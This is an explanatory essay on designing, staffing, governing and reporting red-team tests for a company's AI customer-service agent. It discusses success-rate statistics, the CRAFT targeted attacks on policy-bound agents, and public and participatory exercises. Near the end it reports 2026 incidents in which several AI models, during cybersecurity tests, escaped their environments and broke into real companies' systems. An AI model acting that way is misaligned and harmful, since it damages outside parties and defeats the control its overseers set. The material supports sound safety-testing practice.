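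Chouldechova and colleagues then ran similar experiments themselves. With one try per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except under the settings that made replies most random. In another experiment, they took 160 plain requests from a different study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any attack technique. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Repetition alone therefore worked nearly as well as the best of the 17 techniques in the original study, which had scored 88%, though the comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical.

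A company choosing between two models could make the same mistake. If one supplier reports 5% and the other 30%, the second model may be worse, or its supplier may have tried harder to break it.

### Mistakes by the judge

Even with the same number of tries, a judge that makes different mistakes on different systems can make one look safer. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to see is:

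observed rate = (share of real successes that the judge catches × α) + (share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies, so the observed rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would not reveal that its errors cause the difference between the observed rates.

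In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. A judge that followed fixed rules scored an attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Sometimes the test requests are flawed. One collection of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the collection's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The collection's creators had nevertheless taken a success rate above 80% on these prompts as evidence that OpenAI's ban was ineffective.

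For the website agent, false alarms are mostly a nuisance. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 300 harmless replies will produce about three false alarms, which a person can check in a few minutes. Missed leaks matter more, because nobody normally rereads the replies that passed. A search for the invented address "14 Elm Road" won't find "number fourteen, Elm Road", so somebody should read a sample of the replies the search didn't flag.

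### No leaks in 300 attempts

These illustrative figures assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of causing a leak. The chance of no leak in 300 attempts is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the *95% upper bound*, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 attempts without a leak would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may well be far below the bound, and could be zero, but this test can't show that.

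Suppose the agent will face 100 hostile attempts a month. At the upper bound of about 1%, the company should expect about one leak a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how these figures change with the number of clean attempts.

| Attempts without a leak | Upper bound per attempt | Expected leaks a month at that bound | Chance of at least one leak a month at that bound |
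|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 14 | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% |

So the specification for the website agent was too lenient. It would give the agent access to orders after 300 clean attempts, a result still compatible with a leak every month. To show that the monthly chance of a leak is below 5%, the testers would need nearly twenty times as many clean attempts. They could probably automate these, but restricting the database is still better value.

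The arithmetic matters much less once a leak occurs. One leak in 300 attempts is a rate of only 0.3%, but it proves that a stranger can get a customer's address. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming aims only to prove that a failure is possible, and they exempt such work from most of their criticism. If the executive has already said that a single leaked address is unacceptable, the rate adds little to the decision.

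### Repeated attacks and attackers who learn

The attempts won't really be independent, because the specification calls for 20 attacks, each repeated 15 times. In the extreme case, each attack either always works or never works, so the repeats add no information and the testers have only 20 observations. The upper bound is then 13.9%, as in the first row of the table, and the company can't rule out 14 leaks a month. The correct upper bound is probably somewhere between this one and the one for 300 independent attempts, but the total number of attempts isn't enough to tell where.

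Even the 13.9% figure depends on treating the 20 attacks as a random sample of what hostile visitors will try, when they are actually the most promising ideas that a few testers had in two days. Most visitors will probably be less skilled than the testers, which would make the real rate lower, but a few may be much more skilled.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate measured in one session may not recur in another. They suggest running the test several times to get a rough benchmark. This reduces the effect of randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't test attacks that nobody thought of, because every run uses the same ones.

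Attackers also learn. A test harness sends its 20 attacks whatever the agent replies, while a person who fails can try something else. A person who succeeds may tell others, as Inie and colleagues' interviewees did. The method may then work for everyone who copies it until the company blocks it, and monthly leaks could go from none to a hundred. No rate from before the launch can predict this, so the executive should also ask how quickly staff would notice a leak and switch the agent off.

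### Whether targeted attacks find more

A *generic test* applies a standard library of attacks to any system, whereas a *targeted test* addresses a named concern about one deployment. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) compares generic and targeted attacks on an agent much like the one on the company's website. The tested agent serves an airline's customers, has a written policy on matters such as cancellations, and can change bookings in a simulated database.

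The IBM researchers started with 50 existing airline tasks. They gave all 50 to an agent that had no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. This left 20 tasks in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the forbidden action, so the result didn't depend on how a judge read the conversation.

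Their targeted attacker, CRAFT, is a group of four programs built on language models. One reads the policy and picks out the rules that bear on the customer's request. Two more plan the conversation, and the fourth carries it out. The comparison methods included three established ways of putting pressure on a model, a well-known general jailbreak called DAN, and a simulated customer who simply asks. Each method had four tries at each task, with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent:

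| Method | Success rate per try | Tasks with at least one success in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (targeted) | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65% |
| Simply asking | 42.5% | 60% |
| DAN | 35.0% | 50% |

DAN was less effective than simply asking the agent. A company that tested this agent only with DAN would have concluded that it was about half as vulnerable as testing with CRAFT showed.

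The right-hand column shows that the tries were not independent. If they had been, a 70% chance of success per try would have produced at least one success in 99% of tasks (1 − 0.3⁴), not 85%. CRAFT failed every time on three of the 20 tasks and succeeded in most tries on the other 17.

Some of CRAFT's advantage came from being a more skilful attacker, not only from knowing the policy. It still succeeded in 55.0% of tries without the program that reads the policy. Without its main planning program, its success rate fell to 46.6%, though that program also draws on the policy. A generic tool with better planning might therefore close part of the gap.

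The gap also varied between systems. Against DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT succeeded in 53.8% of tries and simply asking in 52.5%. In a second set of 30 tasks, for an online shop, Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must verify customers' identity before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of CRAFT's tries and never when the customer simply asked. Their discussion gives CRAFT's success rates in the shop as 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for another model, Qwen2.5, but these count a task as a success if any of four tries worked. The per-try rates are 2.5% and 31.7%. The 6.7% and the airline's 70% are therefore different estimands, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing such figures.

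Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences. The best one reminded the agent of the relevant rules before every reply and lowered CRAFT's success rate per try. But with four tries per task, CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks on average. A test with one try per task would have made this defence look much better than it is.

These results have limits, most of which Nakash and colleagues acknowledge. The study used only twenty tasks, and the customers and the database were simulated. CRAFT could read the agent's whole policy, which a real customer often can't. It also didn't learn from one conversation to the next, so a determined person might do better. All five models in the study date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

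Every method in the table was tested with the same 20 goals, which is the more serious limit for the argument that organisational concerns should determine the tests. Even DAN was used to seek a forbidden change to a booking. The study shows that knowledge of the deployment helps an attacker who already has a goal, but it doesn't compare goals from the organisation with goals from a standard library.

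Srivastava and colleagues at the consultancy Infosys agree with Nakash and colleagues on the choice of prompts. They say that tests of a bank's chatbot need prompts about banking, or the success rate will be misleading. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it with an experiment. Toolmakers seem to agree. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental feature that chooses tests according to a policy on what a particular deployment should and shouldn't do. Red Hat promotes asago, an open-source framework that turns governance policies into red-team tests.

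None of this shows that targeted tests reduce later incidents. To find out, researchers would have to follow many deployed systems and record the tests and what went wrong afterwards. Companies that pay for targeted tests are probably more careful in other ways, so it would be hard to attribute a lower incident rate to the tests. Nakash and colleagues also don't say how much it costs to prepare a targeted test compared with running a standard one. For the website agent, targeted tests still look worthwhile, because the alternative is to spend the budget on failures that worry the company less.

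### What the report should contain

The executive needs about a page in plain language, with the evidence behind it. For the stranger who tries to trick the website agent, the page might read as follows, again with invented details:

> We tried to get another customer's details out of the agent, using only the chat window. We ran 20 different attacks 15 times each on the version you plan to launch, and none produced a leak. A computer searched every reply for our invented customers' details, and one of us read 60 of the replies it had cleared. We can't promise that the agent won't leak. If it faces 100 hostile attempts a month and they resemble ours, our result is still compatible with about one leak a month, or as many as 14 if repeating an attack taught us nothing new. It could be worse if somebody finds a method we missed, and we tested only in English. You could accept this risk, pay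 about 50,000 to restrict the database, or launch the agent with access to only the help pages. We recommend restricting the database. If the supplier changes the model, or you change the agent's instructions or access, we would need to repeat the tests before you could rely on this result.

The page gives counts before percentages and avoids the phrase "attack success rate", which a busy reader could mistake for the chance that any attacker will succeed. It also lists what the testers left out. If they had found a leak, the page would start with it, describe what the attacker obtained and rate its severity on the scale the company set beforehand.

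The evidence behind the executive's page should be detailed enough for another team to repeat the work. It needs the number of tries for each attack and the attacks the testers considered but dropped, as well as the conversations and version records they already keep. Chouldechova and colleagues would add the judge's error rates, separately for each system and attack method. Any single overall score from a tool belongs with this evidence, next to the version number, and not on that page.

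Reports on later rounds should give separate results for repeated attacks and new ones. Suppose 15 of 300 attempts (5%) cause a leak, the blue team makes a repair, and the same attacks then cause no leaks. The blue team may have blocked only those attacks. The testers should repeat the old attacks to check the repair and try new ones that the blue team hasn't seen.

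## Who takes part and what each contributes

The testers who invented the first 20 attacks have probably used their best ideas, so some of the new attacks should come from other people. Majumdar and colleagues want a red team to include people with different jobs. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulations, and ethicists for conflicts with the values the system should serve. Specialists in the field would judge what might happen in practice. The group would work out together how the system could fail, rather than compete to find clever ways to break it. The paper argues for this arrangement but doesn't test it.

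A company with one website agent needs a more detailed division of work. Anyone can raise a concern, so the right-hand column of this suggested division lists only the jobs that come after that.

| Who | What they may notice that others miss | Where else they help |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which features customers will use, and which the company plans to add next | Writing the specification |
| Engineering | Which records and tools the agent can reach, and what its logs leave out | Writing the specification, attacking |
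| Security | How an intruder combines several small faults into a break-in | Writing the specification, attacking |
| Legal | Which promises the company would have to honour, and which leaks it would have to report | Deciding severity |
| Finance | What mistaken refunds and repairs would cost | Deciding severity |
| Customer support | How customers phrase their questions, especially when they are upset | Attacking in the role of a confused customer, judging replies |
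| Domain experts | When an answer that sounds right is wrong | Writing the specification, judging replies |
| Affected users | What a failure would do to them | Judging replies, deciding severity |

Customer support is probably the easiest group to forget, but its staff hear about problems that may never reach engineers. For example, a support worker might remember a woman who asked the company to hide her new address because her former husband could still open their shared account. Affected users should also help judge how severe each harm is, because legal and finance staff will tend to focus on harm to the company.

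### Explaining a design to other departments

People can't question a design they don't understand. For *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people who build AI products in cross-functional teams. They found that developers rarely explained their technical choices in a form that designers and product managers could use. Even when those colleagues had the information, they lacked a method for working out what harm a choice might cause.

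Wu and colleagues built a web tool in which a developer describes the plan in blocks, one for each stage of development. Non-technical colleagues then go through the blocks with a checklist for each stage, and a language model plays the parts of people the system might affect.

In a trial with 18 practitioners in six teams, people using AI LEGO found on average nearly three times as many harmful design choices (195% more) as they did with Google Docs and an existing worksheet. The harms they found were also more likely to occur, with a median likelihood rating 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that a better handover helps, though the tool's creators ran the trial. Every team was mixed, so the trial didn't test whether mixed teams do better than teams of engineers. The teams also reviewed plans rather than attacking a working system.

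### How OpenAI uses outside testers

Domain experts and affected users often have to come from outside the company. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises these testers.

OpenAI's own staff first choose what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model may be able to do. Ideally, they write down for each area who might harm whom, and how. They then recruit testers suited to those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, they included misleading and biased images. Once the testers start, they can suggest other areas or make the existing ones more specific.

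Staff also decide which version the testers will use. Testing an early model without safeguards helps developers judge its underlying risks. But that model may not yet do everything the finished one can, and some of its failures may disappear before release. Testing the released product covers what users actually have, but the problems testers find may already have harmed someone. The company with the website agent should mostly give testers the version it plans to launch, since its decision concerns that version.

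Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those testing for known risks may also get a threat model and a set format for their results. Some use the ordinary product, which keeps the test close to normal use. Others use an API or a special page that displays several replies side by side. Testers typically record the prompt, the reply, the type of failure, and how risky they think it is and why.

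Afterwards, staff compare the records with OpenAI's policies and decide what to do when no policy covers a reply. They also turn some findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on the testers' own, then used the enlarged set to check the safeguards. This is a sensible way to get more from testers who are expensive to hire, and a small company could do the same with a dozen good attacks.

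Ahmad and colleagues describe their own company's practice up to 2024 and don't compare outside testers' findings with those of staff. They also admit that outside testers may gain an unfair advantage in research or business from seeing a model early.

A team with outside testers isn't necessarily varied, either. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts on GPT-4, but that most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety, the field that deals with harmful content online.

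### Public exercises

Organisers can also invite almost anyone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises from late 2024 that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to run.

The first took place online with the US standards agency NIST. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models fail in three roles. The aim was to get the meal planner to give harmful advice about food, the travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and the film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

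For the second exercise, the organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers and brought it to a security conference. The team split into two groups and attacked office software that four suppliers had submitted, looking for six kinds of risk. They also judged whether NIST's published list of risks was useful for planning attacks. Choosing people by score is a good way to find skilled attackers, but it may exclude a participant who noticed one important problem and little else.

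In the third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Some took part in person and others online.

Kennedy and colleagues say that the exercises gave meaningful results and that the one in Singapore provided data for new benchmarks. But they don't report how many failures the participants found, how serious these were, or whether a company's own testers would also have found them. Several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, so somebody else should check their conclusion that other countries could use the same approach. So far, the exercises are stronger evidence that organisers can recruit a large and varied group than that such a group finds more failures.

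### Letting the public define harm

The participants in the first exercise didn't choose its three roles, and some might not have thought a film spoiler worth spending an afternoon on. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, objects to this way of involving people. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for the report.

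Singh and colleagues found that most exercises follow the same four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results. Members of the public therefore join after developers have built the system, and they usually contribute prompts. Singh and colleagues want people to influence systems still in development and help decide what counts as harm. They suggest a public discussion of what level of safety people can reasonably expect from AI, starting from the harm people experience in everyday life. They still value the existing events, which teach participants how models fail.

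The Alliance is Pendleton's organisation, so the report doesn't independently support his view that red teaming should start early. Interviews and observation also can't show that earlier involvement would prevent more harm. But the argument for starting early is strong, because testers can count something as a failure only if somebody has defined it as one.

The website agent's severity scale, for example, rates a leaked home address as critical and a leaked purchase as serious, which is one level lower. A customer who bought a pregnancy test on an account shared with their parents might rank them the other way round. The company could learn this by talking briefly to a few customers before anyone writes the specification. Customers will disagree, so the company would still have to choose between their answers.

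### Whether the choice of people changes the results

The best evidence on who should take part comes from *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, the researchers had 225 people attack a language model in 8,360 conversations. Some had to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks. The researchers also compared judges from inside and outside the group.

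| | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that judges said broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Conversations that judges said broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% |

Only the difference on hate speech was statistically significant. According to the paper's text, members of the group flagged 45% of conversations for the two rules together, and other people flagged 30%. However, its tables give the figure for other people as 38% or 39%, which is much closer to the results for each rule separately.

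So it mattered who judged the replies, but there was no clear sign that it mattered who attacked. Members of the group objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while other people objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A panel with only one kind of judge would probably have missed some of these problems.

Raising more objections doesn't prove better judgement, because there was no independent right answer to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets are better placed to judge it, which seems fair. Who does the judging matters less for the main concern about the website agent, because anyone can recognise a leaked address. All the participants lived in the United States and all the attacks were in English, so the result may not hold in other countries or languages.

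*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) helps show where attackers' ideas come from. The study recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this prejudice. One had heard from older students that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor and then disparages the tutor to a friend. Someone who had never looked for tutoring work might not have thought of this scenario.

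The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. But they were rating their own attempts, and nobody from a prestigious university tried the same task, so the study can't show that personal experience led to more failures or worse ones.

No published experiment seems to have given a mixed team and a uniform team the same AI system and compared the number and severity of the failures they found. Such an experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. The teams would need to have the same size, time and training, and the judges shouldn't know which team found each failure. The case for mixed panels of judges is somewhat stronger, but until somebody runs this experiment, the case for mixed teams of attackers rests mostly on its plausibility.

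### Where mixed teams go wrong

A varied team won't help much if its junior members just agree with the most senior person. It helps if each person writes down their concerns before the group discusses them. The company could also have people rate severity individually before any discussion. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, two judges rated each conversation separately and explained their reasons in writing. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third judge read both explanations and added a rating. The third judges usually weighed both arguments carefully, but the researchers didn't compare this method with a meeting or a simple vote.

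Those explanations also showed how easily people can use the same word differently. Some judges thought that a story containing stereotypes "promoted" them, while others thought it only described them. They also disagreed about whether bull riding counted as a dangerous activity. Across all the rules, their agreement was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At the company, "personal data" may mean a legal category to the lawyer and a particular table to the engineer. It would probably help if they agreed on a few examples of what counts and what doesn't before testing starts, though none of these studies measures how much. AI LEGO's results do suggest that a shared description of the system is worth having.

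People from outside the technical team may also not know how to attack a chatbot. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a 20-minute lesson and some optional sample prompts. Most had trouble at first but improved quickly after their first success. They said the samples helped, but that examples about their own subject would have helped more. Since everyone received the lesson and the samples, the study can't show how much either helped. Ahmad and colleagues recommend clear instructions to address the same problem, but they didn't test whether instructions help.

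The weakness of experts is that they may not behave like customers. A lawyer testing the agent's advice on refunds will probably ask a complete and precise question, while a customer may type "where's my money" without an order number.

Weidinger and colleagues' data suggest that this problem is common. They compared samples of conversations from three red-teaming projects with conversations in which real users had complained about a model's behaviour. About 30% of the users' complaints fell into a group that mostly concerned advice and recommendations, compared with fewer than 2% of the conversations in each red-teaming project. The comparison is rough, because the projects tested different models and one project had told its attackers to concentrate on other subjects. Still, people who set out to break a model seem to spend little time on some of the things ordinary users complain about.

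Support staff can supply real questions, with customers' details removed, and the company can let a few customers try the agent before launch. Both remedies are cheap and very likely to help, though none of these studies tests them.

### Harm to the testers

Testing can also hurt the people who do it. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation, in which people review disturbing posts for social media companies. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers see similar material and also have to invent it, perhaps by imagining themselves as a harasser or a trafficker. This may cause *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Employees may be unable to refuse the work, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about it. Gillespie and colleagues draw on earlier research rather than their own measurements.

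In Kim and colleagues' study, the 20 participants reported much more distress and negative emotion after a 45-minute session than before it. They also expected more prejudice from others and rated their group's standing lower, but their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support, with reactions including shame and a pounding heart. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and in interviews, participants said they felt empowered by protecting others from harm.

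This happened despite extensive precautions. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Afterwards, participants were given a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. Everyone received the same protection, so the researchers can't tell whether it worked. They took their final measurements before the breathing exercise, so they don't know how quickly people recovered.

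Other proposals have even less evidence behind them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) borrows ideas from other professions. It suggests that testers should deliberately step out of their role after each session, that employers should present the work as a way to protect users, and that testers should have more secure jobs. Gillespie and colleagues mention content warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and contact with others who do the same work. They say researchers still need to find out which measures help. They also warn organisers not to assume that an event was safe because nobody used the counsellors, since people may avoid counselling out of embarrassment or fear for their jobs. Automated attacks would expose fewer people, but companies might then pay less attention to those who still have to read the results.

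Most of the website agent's tests are tedious rather than distressing. The exceptions are tests of how it responds to threats, abuse or a customer who mentions suicide. The company should let people decline these without giving a reason.

The organisation should also think carefully before asking affected users to attack the agent. Kim and colleagues' participants suffered from doing this, and Weidinger and colleagues found no clear sign that members of a targeted group were better attackers. A customer who is hiding from a former partner could instead help set the severity scale, without having to try to make the agent reveal her address.

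## Who authorises the tests and who acts on the results

A well-chosen team can find a serious problem that nobody then fixes. Suppose the executive in charge of customer service orders the test of the website agent, decides what it covers and edits the report. This executive is the risk owner but is probably also the project's sponsor, whose budget and reputation depend on the launch. Even an honest sponsor might decide that the problem with shared email addresses can wait until next year.

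### Who commissions the team

Under Janssen's rules for a strategic red team, the sponsor loses these powers. The board's audit committee, or another independent committee, commissions the team and records its scope in the minutes. The sponsor can't narrow that scope. The team sees the business case, the suppliers' contracts and the technical plans. If somebody refuses to hand over a document, the team can report the refusal as a finding. Managers may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings, and the committee receives their response separately. The team may not advise on carrying out the project or have a financial interest in its going ahead.

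Janssen considers a team compromised if it reports to the sponsor at all. By that standard, a test the company's own staff run for the executive is compromised, however careful they are.

If the company has no audit committee, it can still get most of the benefit. The finance director could commission the test. The executive could ask the testers to leave something out, but only by giving a written reason that appears in the report. The finance director and the executive would receive the report at the same time, and the executive could add comments but not change the text.

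The scope can also shrink after a test has begun. In 2002, the US military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge, presenting it as an experiment in which the officer playing the enemy would have some freedom to act. The officer later complained about how it had gone. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) concluded that the organisers had arranged events in a way that ruled out free play, so the game was more a demonstration than an experiment. If the executive tells the testers halfway through to stop trying shared accounts, the report should include that instruction.

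### Independence and inside knowledge

A team can also be so independent that nobody listens to it. The Board, a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined red teams across the Department of Defense, and its chairman called the department's record with them "mixed at best". The Board counted both devil's advocates and people who play an enemy as red teams, as Zenko later did in his book, so its advice covers strategic and tactical work.

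The Board thought that much of the difficulty was in balancing a red team's independence against its contact with the people it challenges. Managers may "capture" a team that gets too close to them, or the team may start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear. A team that is too distant becomes just another outside critic, and the Board remarked that the department already had plenty of unpaid ones.

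Missile defence had examples of both problems. Some of its red teams worked out how an enemy might get past American defences, but they had almost no contact with the engineers building those defences, and their work tended to have little effect on the programme. In another project, small groups of young officers and civilians, who were given no secret information, designed and often built devices to defeat the defences. Several of these devices flew in real tests, but the Board couldn't tell whether the project had much influence. Red teams that exchanged detailed information with the engineers seemed more promising, but the department found them hard to keep going.

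The Navy did better with a team that looked for ways an enemy could threaten its nuclear missile submarines. The team began work in the early 1970s and was still running in 2003. It knew the submarine programme in detail, had steady funding, and answered to a senior official outside the programme's management who could order repairs.

The company could copy this part of the Navy's arrangement. Its testers could read the agent's instructions, see its logs and talk to the engineers every day, as long as the finance director decides whether the testers have done their job. The threat model would still require some tests to use only the access a visitor has.

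The Board relied on its members' experience and on what the organisations told it, and didn't compare programmes that followed its advice with programmes that didn't. The submarine team also had a clear national purpose and the funding to support it, and few companies will treat testing a customer-service agent as that important or fund it as well. The Board thought an organisation's culture might matter more than anything else, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams are often hostile to them.

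Janssen and the Board disagree about whether a red team should help with repairs. Janssen forbids the red team to advise on implementation. The Board wants the blue team to get better solutions from the exercise, and describes an Air Force red team that recommended improvements. Janssen's rule makes sense when a consultant reviewing a plan hopes to be paid for carrying it out. After a technical test it would be wasteful, because the tester who got the address out of the agent probably knows best how it happened. Testers should be free to suggest repairs, but someone other than the repair's designer should decide whether it works.

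### What the test may touch

The person who commissions a test must also set its *test limits*, the written rules on what the test may touch, how it is isolated, who authorised it and when it must stop. Several of the largest AI companies learned in 2026 that their test limits were inadequate.

In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment (Fortune, 2026). They had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which one of its Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems.

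In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems, had set up the environments. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how the environments were configured.

One fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, a model attacked the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another model published a malicious software package in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

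Meta disclosed a similar case a week later. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give more details about what the model did.

Google's case became public only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using credentials it found in public. Irregular had told Google at the end of July. Google said the model stopped in all three cases and did no damage, so the company saw no need to announce them publicly, though it made sure the three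 companies knew.

All these accounts come from the companies that made the models. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

### Analysing the risks of the test itself

In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, above all those that outside companies ran. It may have missed them because the tests ran on separate machines with no route to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data. Someone asking what Anthropic could lose would have rated the tests as safe, even though they put people unconnected to Anthropic at risk.

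A premortem on the test could have started from a different failure, in which the test had harmed somebody who had nothing to do with it. The group might then have asked whether any of the fictional companies had real namesakes, or which of the two firms had checked the internet connection. These questions are easier to think of in hindsight, and nobody has tested whether a premortem would have caught the problem. But it would have taken only about an hour, and asking about namesakes requires no technical knowledge.

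Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it said it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

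The later assessment also suggests that written limits can help, but only partly. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with added clues that the attack on the namesake company was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But the model that published the malicious package mostly carried on even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In simulations based on the incidents, this model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often to rely on an instruction alone. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

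Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models while it made changes. It now asks every organisation that runs such tests to:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it;
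- state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("you do not have internet access");
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

In a separate case in August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Where a test needs that access, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

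Google and Irregular have said less about what they changed, and outsiders can check little of what they have said. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing process. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told reporters that it had fixed all the known problems on its side weeks earlier.

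Monitoring would have mattered a good deal even with the internet left open. The Office of Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

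The website agent's tests are much less dangerous, since nobody is asking the agent to break into anything. They could still hurt outsiders. If the trial version can send real emails, 300 attempts might produce 300 puzzling messages to real customers. If it can issue refunds, a successful trick would cost real money. An automated attack tool that chooses its own methods also needs limits of its own, because it might wander from the trial version to the live website. The company's test limits could fit on one page:

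| Question | Answer for the website agent |
|---|---|
| What may the testers touch? | The trial version of the agent, the invented customers and the test accounts |
| What must they leave alone? | The live website, real customers' records and every other company's systems |
| What separates the trial version from the live one? | It has no connection to the real database, email or payments. Somebody who didn't build it checks each connection before every round |
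| Who authorised the test? | The finance director, by name and date. The supplier has agreed in writing to attacks on its model |
| What stops the test? | A real customer's details appear, a message leaves the trial version, or a tool goes outside the permitted list |
| Who can stop it? | Any tester, without asking first |
| Who tells people outside the company? | The company's lawyer, as soon as the testers know whom they have affected |

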